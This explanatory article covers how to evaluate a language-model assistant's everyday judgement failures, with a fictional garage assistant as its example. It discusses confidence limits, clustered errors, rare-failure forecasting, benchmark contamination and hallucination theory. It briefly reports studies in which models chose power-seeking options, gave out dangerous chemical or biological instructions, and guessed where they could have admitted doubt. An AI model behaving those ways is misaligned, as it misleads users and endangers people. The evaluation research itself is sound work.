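At least one model's answer fits the reading that the car is already at the car wash. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking there and then driving the car through. But most of the wrong answers talked about fuel and the short distance, and didn't mention that possibility. Wu and colleagues asked about a car wash "50 meters away from my home", which at least makes clear where the trip starts. Gemini and DeepSeek still recommended walking, and one of them added that the only reason to drive would be difficulty walking. In Jo's study, most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers were still wrong when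 it was told where the car was parked.

Ambiguity may therefore explain some of the human errors, but probably few of the models' errors. The tester can remove the ambiguity by writing "My car is parked at home and needs new tyres." This wording specifies where the car is but still leaves the assistant to work out that the user has to take the car.

### When a baseline flatters people

The conditions of a human test can change who wins. An earlier study had concluded that people understand simple English statements better than language models do. Its people scored about 90% on puzzles such as one in which Lucy and Flavia avoid Franck, and the question is whether Franck avoided anyone. (The expected answer is no.)

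*A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) tested 120 people on the same puzzles. Those who could look back at the statement while answering scored 85.2%, and those who couldn't scored 73.0%. GPT-4 scored 81%, and a newer OpenAI reasoning model got everything right.

They also dispute the marking. In 40% of the puzzles, the verb was one like "kiss" or "greet", which people often do to each other. If Mary kissed Alice, for example, the expected answer was that Mary was not kissed, although a reader might reasonably assume that Alice kissed her back. People and the weaker models did worse on these puzzles. Two coders re-marked the models' longer answers and judged that the original study had scored 25% of them wrongly or too harshly. The published version, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026), concludes that the earlier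 study overestimated people and underestimated models.

The complaint about marking is convincing. It is less clear that people should have to answer from memory, because a language model has the whole statement available while it answers. People still did better than GPT-4 when they could reread. For the garage's assistant, it is fairer to let people reread when measuring the human baseline, since customers' messages stay on the screen. The tester should report the chosen conditions next to the score.

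### What a clean run can prove

Suppose an assistant gives a wrong answer to some question with probability *p*. The chance that it answers correctly ten times in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with ten right answers, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

If a model's true failure rate were above 26%, it would give ten right answers in a row less than 5% of the time, so 26% is the one-sided 95% upper limit. Each of the five models with perfect scores in the Opper test could therefore still be wrong about one time in four.

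For *n* tests without a failure, the same equation gives *n* log(1 − *p*) = log 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, log(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*:

| Tests without a failure | Exact limit | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A single failure in 300 tests raises the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

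Ten runs allow only a rough comparison with people. By a similar calculation, seven right answers out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93% (a two-sided 95% range), so GPT-5 could be well above or well below the human rate of 71.5%. The 40 models with two or fewer right answers are clearly below that rate on this wording, because even two out of ten gives an upper limit of 56%.

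The usual formula for a margin of error fails on small tests. It calculates the standard error (the typical size of the random error in a score) as √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), where *s* is the share of right answers and *n* is the number of items. A score of ten out of ten gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that margins of error calculated this way are usually much too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and recommends other methods. The exact calculation above is one alternative.

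All of these limits apply only to the conditions of the test, including the exact question and prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the 100-metre car-wash question correctly 100 times out of 100 when its instructions consisted only of a set reasoning procedure. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 3% for its failure rate with that prompt. When the same procedure was part of a longer prompt of the kind used in products, the model answered correctly 0 times out of 20 in one version and 6 times out of 20 in another.

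### Why six wordings are not six tests

The 3/*n* rule also requires independent tests, meaning that a failure on one item doesn't make a failure on another more likely. Different wordings of the same question aren't independent. In the earlier test by Li and colleagues, each of the seven models preferred the same answer for all six wordings of the car-wash question, so the last five wordings added almost no information.

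Suppose the tester writes 50 scenarios, words each in six ways and gets 300 right answers. If the answers within a scenario always agree, there are only 50 independent tests, and the upper limit on the error rate is 3/50, or 6%, instead of 3/300, or 1%.

Clustered standard errors make a similar correction when some answers are wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends them for any test whose questions come in related groups. The calculation starts with the ordinary standard error and adds a term for each pair of answers in the same group:

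SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1/*n*²) × the sum of (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

Here *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores of two different answers in a group (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and *s̄* is the overall average. The sum counts every pair in both orders. If answers in a group tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If the answers are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

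In an invented example, an assistant answers 300 questions, made up of six wordings of each of 50 scenarios. It gets all six wordings right in 40 scenarios and all six wrong in the other 10, so its score is 80%. The ordinary standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 300), or 2.3 points, which gives a 95% range of about 75% to 85%. The extra terms for pairs of wordings within the same scenario add up to 240, and dividing by 300² gives 0.00267. The clustered standard error is √(0.00053 + 0.00267), or 5.7 points, which widens the range to about 69% to 91%. An 80% score on 50 independent questions would have the same standard error.

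Real tests show similar differences. On DROP, where many questions share a paragraph, Miller found that accounting for clustering tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, the standard error nearly doubled. The formula doesn't help when a run has no errors, because every score then equals the average, so the tester has to count scenarios instead.

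Repeated answers to one question also form a group. They measure how often the assistant fails that question, not how it will do on others. In an example from Miller, where questions are spread evenly from very hard to very easy, asking each question six times cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by 5/9. More repeats can bring the total reduction close to 2/3 but never above it. Using six times as many questions, each asked once, would require the same number of answers and cut the variance by 5/6.

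Miller advises against lowering the temperature to stop the answers from varying, unless the tester wants to study the model at that lower setting. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At a lower temperature, an assistant that normally gives the right answer 60% of the time might give it every time, and the tester would miss the failures that customers will see 40% of the time.

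Even results from different models may not be independent. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, chorrocks reran the car-wash test and found that four versions of GPT gave the same wrong answer word for word when thinking was off. Chance can also change how models rank. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these statistics, reports that one model's results can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models.

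### Forecasting failures too rare to see

If a system answers 1,000 independent test questions without a failure, its true failure rate could still be 0.3%, or about 300 failures in 100,000 conversations. If one of those failures could kill somebody, the tester needs a more precise estimate, but may not be able to run 100,000 test questions.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each question by measuring how likely it is to cause a failure, which they call its elicitation probability. Two questions may both get a safe answer on the first attempt, even if one would produce a dangerous answer once in 50 attempts and the other once in a million. Testers can estimate the elicitation probability by asking the question many times, or sometimes calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each token.

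The forecast relies on a regularity in the riskiest questions. The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each test question.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of how rare it is (the top 1 in 100, the top 1 in 1,000 and so on). The points should lie close to a straight line.
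4. Extend the line to the number of questions expected after release, and convert the score back into a probability.

This invented example uses 1,000 questions about brakes and two points instead of ten. The top 1 in 100 questions has a 1% chance of getting dangerous advice, which gives a score of −1.53. For the top 1 in 1,000, the chance is 5% and the score is −1.10. The score rises by 0.43 each time the questions become ten times rarer, so the forecast for the top 1 in 10,000 is −0.67, or a 14% chance. For the top 1 in 100,000 it is −0.24, or 28%. Among 100,000 questions, the garage should therefore expect about one that gets dangerous advice more than a quarter of the time.

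The method can also estimate the chance of at least one failure across all conversations, which can be high even when no single question is very risky. If each of 100,000 questions has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), so some forecasts were off by much more than that.

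They also forecast how often models would choose options such as seeking power in multiple-choice questions, with an average error of only 0.05 in probability. Nobody seems to have tried the method on basic judgement errors, and the published tests used Claude models from 2024.

The method assumes that customers' questions will resemble the test questions, so its forecasts won't account for a new kind of request, such as questions about a car model that comes out next year. It also assumes that the straight line continues beyond the data. The line is fitted to only ten points, so one unusual question can tilt it. The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many questions as the test, which is still far fewer than a large chat service receives.

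The amount of grading is another obstacle. Asking 1,000 questions 100 times each means grading 100,000 answers, and if almost none are failures, there is too little data to fit a line. For the garage, the method makes most sense for a few dangerous errors that a program can recognise. A high forecast risk is a good reason to delay release, but a low one is a weaker reason to go ahead, because about a third of the forecasts were too low.

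### When a test question becomes famous

A question can stop working as a test once too many people have discussed it. The original car-wash post drew 943 comments on the discussion site Hacker News, according to Jo. Models trained on such pages may have learned the answer, as Danilevsky suggested in IBM's article, without getting better at similar questions.

Contamination sometimes leaves direct evidence. OpenAI's audit found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 programming tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One task needed a setting that its description didn't specify, yet the model's written reasoning referred to the software version in which that setting first appeared.

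OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, to see what they could recall. All three reproduced parts of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, produced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but it doesn't measure how much that raised their scores. A model that can't recite an answer may also have seen it, since a model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it.

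Fresh variants, which keep the structure of a famous question but change its details, test for contamination without the model having to recite anything. Willison (2026) describes such a check on a well-known informal test that asks models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Another tester combined eight animals with six vehicles and gave each of the 48 prompts to seven models three times. If developers had trained their models for the famous prompt, the drawings of a pelican on a bicycle should have been better than the rest. They weren't, even after allowing for some combinations being harder to draw.

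For the car-wash question, the tester could write 50 new scenarios in which an object has to be at the destination, and check with people that they are about as easy as the original. If the assistant always gets the famous question right but only 60% of the new ones, contamination is possible but unproven, because the famous question might be one the assistant could answer without having seen it. The evidence would be stronger if an update fixed the assistant's answers to the famous question in all its usual wordings but left its score on the new scenarios unchanged.

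A variant in which the car is already at the car wash is also useful, because an assistant that has memorised the answer "drive" will probably still give it.

New variants become less reliable as tests once they are public, because they can end up in training data. OpenAI recommends writing tests privately, putting published ones behind a password and adding canary strings, which are unusual pieces of text that let developers find test files and remove them from the data. The garage can keep its variants off the internet and write new ones before each major update.

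## Testing whether the model lacks the knowledge or fails to use it

Suppose the tester has confirmed that the garage's assistant often tells customers to walk to a nearby branch for a wheel alignment. The assistant may never have learned that the car has to be there. The easiest way to check is to open a new conversation and ask, "Does a car have to be at the garage for a wheel alignment?" This is an elicitation test. It checks for the knowledge directly and leaves out the short distance and the choice between walking and driving, which may have contributed to the error. It takes a few minutes and doesn't require access to the model's weights or training data.

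If the assistant reliably answers yes, and also says the car doesn't have to be there when a customer pays a bill, it has the fact in some usable form. A simple data gap can't be the whole explanation, although the data may have lacked examples of applying the fact, such as people deciding how to travel to a garage.

### SaliTrap

In July 2026, Wu and colleagues applied this test to everyday errors using SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 questions in four classes. Each question is a request for help with a plan that can't work, and the flaw is surrounded by numbers (six on average) that invite calculation. The last two columns give the share of questions on which each model avoided the trap, meaning it pointed out the flaw and didn't go along with the plan.

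| Class | Questions | Example | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | 195 | Carrying 300 kg of sand in an open funnel | 30.3% | 52.8% |
| Environmental mismatch | 164 | Navigating by compass in a very strong magnetic field | 45.7% | 39.0% |
| Temporal or physiological violation | 301 | Studying the day after tomorrow to improve a past exam result | 62.5% | 42.9% |
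| Rule mismatch | 485 | Paying a supermarket with amusement-park tokens | 63.1% | 46.4% |

Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of all questions. GPT-5.5 followed with 45.5%, eight models scored below 30%, and MiniMax-M2.7 came last with 8.8%. Wu and colleagues describe missing prerequisites, the class closest to the car wash question, as consistently the hardest, but it was the easiest class for GPT-5.5.

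As the researchers point out, these scores don't measure how often models make such errors in ordinary use. A question entered the set only if a model had failed it, and programs rewrote many candidate questions to make the flaw harder to spot. The models used for this selection, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also among the 12 in the results. There is also no human baseline, so it isn't certain that most people would spot every flaw among so many numbers.

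### Naming the problem and going along with it

Some responses pointed out the flaw and then supplied the plan anyway. GLM-5.1 did this on 44.0% of the questions and Kimi-K2 on 42.4%. If a model writes that sand will run out of a funnel and then calculates how many trips it would take with the funnel, it has the relevant knowledge but fails to use it.

Wu and colleagues say that GLM-5.1 complies 86.2% of the time after recognising the trap, and Kimi-K2 81.8%. These percentages overstate how often that happens, because they leave out every response in which the model named the flaw and declined. With those responses included, GLM-5.1 went along with the plan in about 62% of the cases where it named the flaw early (44.0 / (44.0 + 27.1)), and Kimi-K2 in about 64%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figure falls from 53.1% to about 20%.

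A similar gap can appear between a model's written reasoning and its final answer. *RPCBench* (2026), which tests language models that make recommendations, examined 31,172 responses from seven reasoning models. In 27% of the cases where the reasoning identified a faulty premise, the final answer didn't. A tester who can see the model's reasoning should read it before asking further questions, because the missing fact may already be there. An answer that doesn't mention the faulty premise may still account for it, so the tester also has to check what the model recommended.

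### What the re-elicitation recovered

Wu and colleagues went back to four models and repeated the questions on which each had named the flaw but gone along with the plan. They used three conditions:

- The hint condition warned that the premise might be impossible and asked the model to judge this first. The original question followed.
- The reveal condition said that the question was a trap with an impossible premise, and asked the model to identify it. The original question followed here too.
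- The context-free condition dropped the original question. It showed the model a one-sentence statement of the flaw and asked whether the statement was realistic, and why.

The table shows how many of these failures turned into correct responses. The last column is calculated from the published failure rates.

| Model | Hint | Reveal | Context-free | Share of the model's failures that the researchers re-asked |
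|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.5% | 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 92.9% | 92.8% | 90.1% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1% | 95.5% | 94.1% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 90.4% | 91.3% | 21% |

Only the context-free condition removes the task, and in it every model showed the relevant knowledge in at least 90% of cases. Wu and colleagues therefore conclude that the failure is one of "elicitation, not competence".

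The test doesn't fully support this conclusion. The models had already named the flaw in every case that the researchers re-asked, so it's no surprise that they could name it again. A data gap is most plausible where a response never mentioned the flaw, and the researchers didn't re-ask those questions. DeepSeek-R1 failed about 76% of SaliTrap, but the context-free condition recovered knowledge on only about 15% of the full set (0.161 × 0.913). DeepSeek-R1 quite likely also knows that funnels have holes in the cases where it didn't say so, but this experiment doesn't show it. The paper is more careful in an appendix, which says that such comparisons alone don't establish a causal claim about what a model knows.

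### Defining a concept and applying it

The direct question in SaliTrap concerned one particular flaw. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines more generally whether a model that can define a concept can also use it.

They start from why exams work for people. Somebody who wrongly thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and also write faulty haikus, so asking for the definition reveals the misunderstanding. To put this formally, let *f* be a way of interpreting a concept, a function that marks each possible definition or example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and let *f*\* be the correct interpretation. A keystone is a smallest set *S* of questions such that, for every interpretation *f* that people actually hold,

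if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for all *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

The guarantee covers only interpretations that people hold. A model might answer everything in *S* correctly and still have *f* ≠ *f*\*, because it misunderstands the concept in a way no person would. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin's fake villages. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, fails to complete a poem in that scheme, and then correctly says that its own words don't rhyme.

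To measure how often models can define a concept but fail to use it, researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers gave it three kinds of task involving that concept and calculated a "potemkin rate" from its errors. The rate was 0.55 for deciding whether something was an example of the concept, and 0.40 each for producing an example and editing one.

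The first rate, 0.55, means that about 28% of the answers were wrong. A model that guesses would get half of the yes-or-no questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make guessing score 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the discussion site LessWrong, objects to the doubling and puts the undoubled error rates at 28%, 20% and 20%. But the original paper describes doubling only the first rate, in which case the other two are 40%.

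The critic also objects that there is no human baseline, which is the more serious problem. Students who can define Pareto optimality also make mistakes when they apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of errors that people who understand the concept wouldn't make, but examples can't show how often people make mistakes. The critic guesses that people's error rate is below 20–30%, and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise poorly.

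Another objection is that a single definition is too weak a test of understanding, since a teacher would also want to see a student work through a few cases. The researchers therefore counted a concept as understood only if the model had also classified several examples correctly. Under this stricter test, performance on further examples was only modestly better.

They also tested whether models were consistently wrong or contradicted themselves. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judged which it was. GPT-4o's answers conflicted 32% of the time, but those of o3-mini, a reasoning model, conflicted only 1.5% of the time (0.64 and 0.03 on the doubled scale). The garage can use this check without an answer key. The tester could ask the assistant for five jobs that require the car and five that don't, then ask in a new conversation for each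 job whether it requires the car.

A second automated procedure, in which models wrote, answered and graded their own exam questions, gave a rate of 0.62. The paper calls this a lower bound, but this rate is also doubled, so the models' grades were wrong about 31% of the time. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and most of the concepts are harder than those in a basic judgement test, so the rates are a poor guide to how a current assistant will handle a wheel alignment. The method of testing separately whether a model can state a rule and whether it can use it still applies.

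### Whether a prompt can bring the knowledge into use

If a model has the knowledge, changing the prompt might be enough to get the model to use it. In Jo's first car-wash study, in February 2026, the STAR template raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 0% to 85%. The template asks the model to write out the situation, task, action and result before giving its advice. The task line was about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct responses, and about getting the person there in the three wrong ones. The template added no facts about cars, so the model must already have had the knowledge it needed.

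Jo also challenged the wrong answers by asking, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" Without any template, the model corrected itself 95% of the time. Jo acknowledges that the question is leading and that "Are you sure?" would have been a fairer test.

The March follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, tested the template inside an interview-coaching product's longer prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score with the template fell from 100% to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to state its conclusion before it has reasoned. In a separate trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk." and then explained that the car had to be driven there.

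This is plausible, because reasoning that comes after the conclusion can't improve it. But Jo didn't remove those instructions to see whether the answers recovered. The follow-up also didn't test Claude Sonnet 4.6 without the template, so the newer model may have needed less help from it.

In the 30% condition, six of the 20 responses recommended driving, but only two of those mentioned that the car had to be there. Another five gave that reason but not the right advice. A simple pattern-matching program scored the responses and may have misread a few. Both studies use one question and one family of models, so they can only suggest what to look for. The garage can ask its assistant the direct question both with and without the product's full prompt. If the assistant answers correctly only without the prompt, the cause is in the prompt.

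Wu and colleagues tested prompts on all of SaliTrap with two models. The most effective was an instruction to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions met the basic requirements of the task, and to stop if they didn't. It raised avoidance from 25.9% to 57.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 13.4% to 42.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers say prompting "substantially closes the gap", although the models still failed 42.6% and 57.5% of the questions.

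The least effective prompt made the model state in its first step whether the premise was feasible. With this prompt, only 0.2% of GLM-5.1's responses were classified as ignoring the flaw, but just 43.8% avoided the trap. Most of the remaining responses must have mentioned the flaw and still gone along with the plan. Getting a model to write down the relevant fact therefore does not always change what it recommends.

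On CORE-100, only one of twelve combinations of prompt and model improved selectivity, and only by 0.04. Differences between the tests may explain why prompts helped more on SaliTrap. Every plan in SaliTrap is impossible, so a prompt that makes a model reject more plans of any kind will raise its score. On CORE-100, the same change would be an error whenever the constraint didn't apply. The SaliTrap models also had far more room to improve, since the four models in the CORE-100 prompt test already chose the required action at least 87% of the time when the constraint applied. The response formats differ too: SaliTrap requires a model to reject the plan in free text, while CORE-100 offers two labelled options.

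Both results can therefore be correct. The prompts make models object more often, but SaliTrap can't show whether the models have become better at telling flawed plans from sound ones. Replacing the funnel with a bucket would give a matched question in which the plan works. If the prompt also made the model reject that plan, much of the gain would come from the model objecting more often whether or not a plan works.

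### How the direct question can mislead

A direct question may reveal the answer. In SaliTrap's reveal condition, the model was told that the premise was impossible, and in the context-free condition it was shown a statement of the flaw, so it only had to agree that the plan couldn't work. A model that calls every strange plan impossible would have done well in both. The garage's tester should mix questions about jobs that need the car with questions about errands that don't, and calculate selectivity as for any other matched pair. An open question, such as "What does a customer need to bring for a wheel alignment?", reveals less. But it can miss knowledge the model has, since even a mechanic might answer "the keys" without thinking to mention the car.

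The tester may also have asked about the wrong piece of knowledge. To give the right advice, a model must combine the fact that the car has to be at the garage with the fact that a customer who walks leaves the car behind, so the tester needs to ask about each fact separately. One response in Jo's first study recommended walking and added, "You can drive your car through the wash bay when you arrive." The response included the car in the wash but didn't account for how it would get there if the customer walked.

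Reciting a rule also doesn't show that a model can use it, as the results on definitions suggest. The tester can ask a question that applies the rule without repeating the original choice, such as "A customer walked here for a wheel alignment and left the car at home. What can the mechanic do?" If the assistant gets this right but still tells the next customer to walk, it has learned more than the rule's wording, and the tester can concentrate on finding what overrides that knowledge. If it can state the rule but gets this question wrong, the training data may have included the rule without enough examples of its use.

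A wrong answer to the direct question doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. Models can fail to retrieve a fact when the question reverses the order in which the training text states it, an effect known as the reversal curse. The tester should therefore try several wordings, in both orders, before searching the training data for a gap.

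## Looking for the gap in the training data

Suppose the garage's assistant fails the direct question about wheel alignment however the tester words it. It may never have learned that the car has to be at the garage, and the tester wants to search the training data to find out. A large model's training text can run to trillions of tokens, so it helps to know beforehand what kind of knowledge is likely to be missing.

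A hallucination is a plausible falsehood, such as an invented birthday. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining produces some hallucinations even if the training data contain no errors. They published a peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in 2026.

### Why generating is at least as hard as recognising

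The argument compares two tasks, generating valid text and recognising it. It has four steps:

1. Divide all plausible texts into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. Assume that the training data come only from *V*.
2. Build an "is it valid?" test. Half of its items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and half are errors picked at random.
3. Use the language model as the judge. It accepts a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors.
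4. Compare how often the judge is wrong (err_iiv) with how often the model generates an error (err).

The result is a lower limit on the model's error rate:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the judge can be wrong. An error that the judge accepts made up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice as much. Valid texts that the judge rejects each have a low probability, and together they can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of what the model writes. A calibrated model gives low-probability texts about as much total probability as they have in the training data, so most of the remaining probability must go to errors.

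The two terms at the end are corrections. The first, |*V*|/|*E*|, is small when there are many wrong answers for each right one. The second, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model generates texts above the threshold and how often such texts occur in the training data. Kalai and colleagues compare this to checking whether a forecaster's average prediction of rain matches how often it rained. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, rescaling some of the probabilities could lower the training penalty.

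For example, suppose the training data never mention a person's birthday, so the model gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. This is correct for all the dates except the true one, which makes err_iiv 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The formula therefore gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

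The same formula gives no useful lower limit for a choice between walking and driving. With one right answer and one wrong one, |*V*|/|*E*| is 1, and the limit works out at zero. Kalai and colleagues have a separate result for multiple-choice questions. With two options, the error rate is at least as high as the lowest misclassification rate the model could achieve with any weights. Their example is an old type of model that uses only the previous two words. After "completely out of", it can't distinguish a sentence that should continue with "her mind" from one that should continue with "his mind", so across the two it must be wrong at least half the time. More data wouldn't help, because the limit comes from what the model can represent.

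### Facts that appear only once

The theory's best-known prediction concerns facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Alan Turing devised a method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a model's training data contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people who are mentioned only once. Turing's method estimates a 200 in 1,000 chance that the next mention will be about somebody new. The model has no information about that person's birthday, so its guess will almost always be wrong. The facts that appear once can therefore be used to estimate how many facts the data left out. A model could memorize every fact that appears once and still make these errors, because the errors are about people missing from the data.

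The exact statement has its own corrections. Let *N* be the number of training examples and sr the share of them whose fact appears only once. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here |*E*| is the number of wrong answers per question, or 364 for a birthday. The third term allows for chance in which facts the data happen to include, and it matters more than the short version of the prediction suggests. This table gives the lower limit for a perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0) when 20% of the facts appear once:

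| Training examples (*N*) | Correction for chance | Lower limit on errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 points | None |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |

The limit is close to the best possible for large *N*, because Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method makes hardly more errors than this. The prediction fits the observation that models rarely get country capitals wrong, since these appear many times in the data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) also cites simulations by Miao and Kearns in which hallucinations rose with the novelty of the training set, as the theory predicts.

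The limit applies to pretrained models that are still calibrated. After post-training, a product can avoid it by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered only from a database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward.

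### Why scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess when they could decline to answer because of the way developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting doubt. Of ten popular tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

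They propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model so in the question. If the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*) points, answering raises a model's average score only when its chance of being right is above *t*. With *t* at 0.75, the penalty is three points, so a model with a 60% chance of being right should decline to answer.

In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tried this on 4,326 factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice, compared its two answers and declined if they disagreed. This check reduced wrong answers but also lowered ordinary accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points. When the question stated that declining would earn half a point, which creates the same incentive as deducting one point for a mistake, the check raised all four models' scores. The experiment shows that ordinary scoring would discourage a developer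 from adopting the check, but not how much of any model's guessing came from developers' decisions against such checks.

For the garage, this matters most when the assistant may lack a fact, such as whether a small branch stocks a certain battery. "I don't know" is a good answer there, but not when a customer asks whether to bring the car for a wheel alignment. The tester can still avoid rewarding guesses on that question by giving credit if the assistant asks something sensible, such as where the car is now.

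### How far the theory reaches

The prediction about facts seen once applies only to arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. The earlier paper behind it, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), limits its result to facts whose truth can't be determined from the training data. As Uzunoglu and colleagues explain, nobody can work out from a rule that *The Shining* came out in 1977. But a model can learn how to compare decimals and then judge that 2.345754 is less than 8.754, even if it has never seen those two numbers together.

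The garage example involves both kinds of knowledge. A branch's Saturday opening hours are arbitrary, so if they appear on one web page or none, the theory gives a good reason to expect mistakes. But a mechanic can't align the wheels of a car that is somewhere else. This follows from how physical work is done, and a person who had never heard of wheel alignment could work it out from the name. For facts that can be worked out this way, the share that appear once in the training data therefore doesn't predict how often a model will get them wrong.

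The proofs also need an assumption that doesn't suit everyday judgement. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on the same limits, distinguishes the claim that a calibrated model must make some errors from the claim about how many. It notes that one form of the Kalai and Vempala limit no longer constrains the error rate when the training set is large enough. To avoid this, Kalai and Vempala assume that, given the training data, unseen statements have equal expected probabilities. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for advice about errands, because general knowledge already rules out most of the bad advice.

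Uzunoglu and colleagues relax this assumption for scientific discovery. They add a middle group of unseen statements that the training data make plausible but don't confirm. If each statement in this group has an even chance of being true, a model will produce, on average, one falsehood for every discovery it makes there. They also trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences. Models whose training data had a higher share of facts that appeared only once made more correct discoveries, which a simple count of gaps in the data wouldn't predict. But proposing chemical formulas is a very different task from deciding whether to take the car.

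Kalai and colleagues describe a case that doesn't fit their count. Books and articles tend to be mentioned in many places, so few of them should appear only once in the training data, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. The researchers suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

The preprint's closest example to a basic judgement error is the question "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" It suggests that such questions may be unlikely to appear in the training data and so mislead some models, but it doesn't count how often they appear. The riddle is old, so a search might well find many copies.

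### What the early counts found

Researchers have tested the data-gap explanation more directly by counting how often something occurs in the training data and comparing the counts with accuracy. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues did this for arithmetic in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022). They used models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, and counted how often the numbers in each problem appeared in it. The models were more accurate on problems with common numbers. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of the numbers than for the least common tenth.

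Multiplying by an uncommon number is no harder in principle than multiplying by a common one of similar size, so a model that had learned a general way to multiply should not have shown such a large difference. The models were small and weak by today's standards, and the result is now of historical interest, but it established the method of tracing errors to gaps in the training data.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues took a set of factual questions and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of each question and its answer. For a question about where a poet was born, they would count the documents that name both the poet and the town. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered about 25% of the questions with around 10 such documents and over 55% of those with around 10,000.

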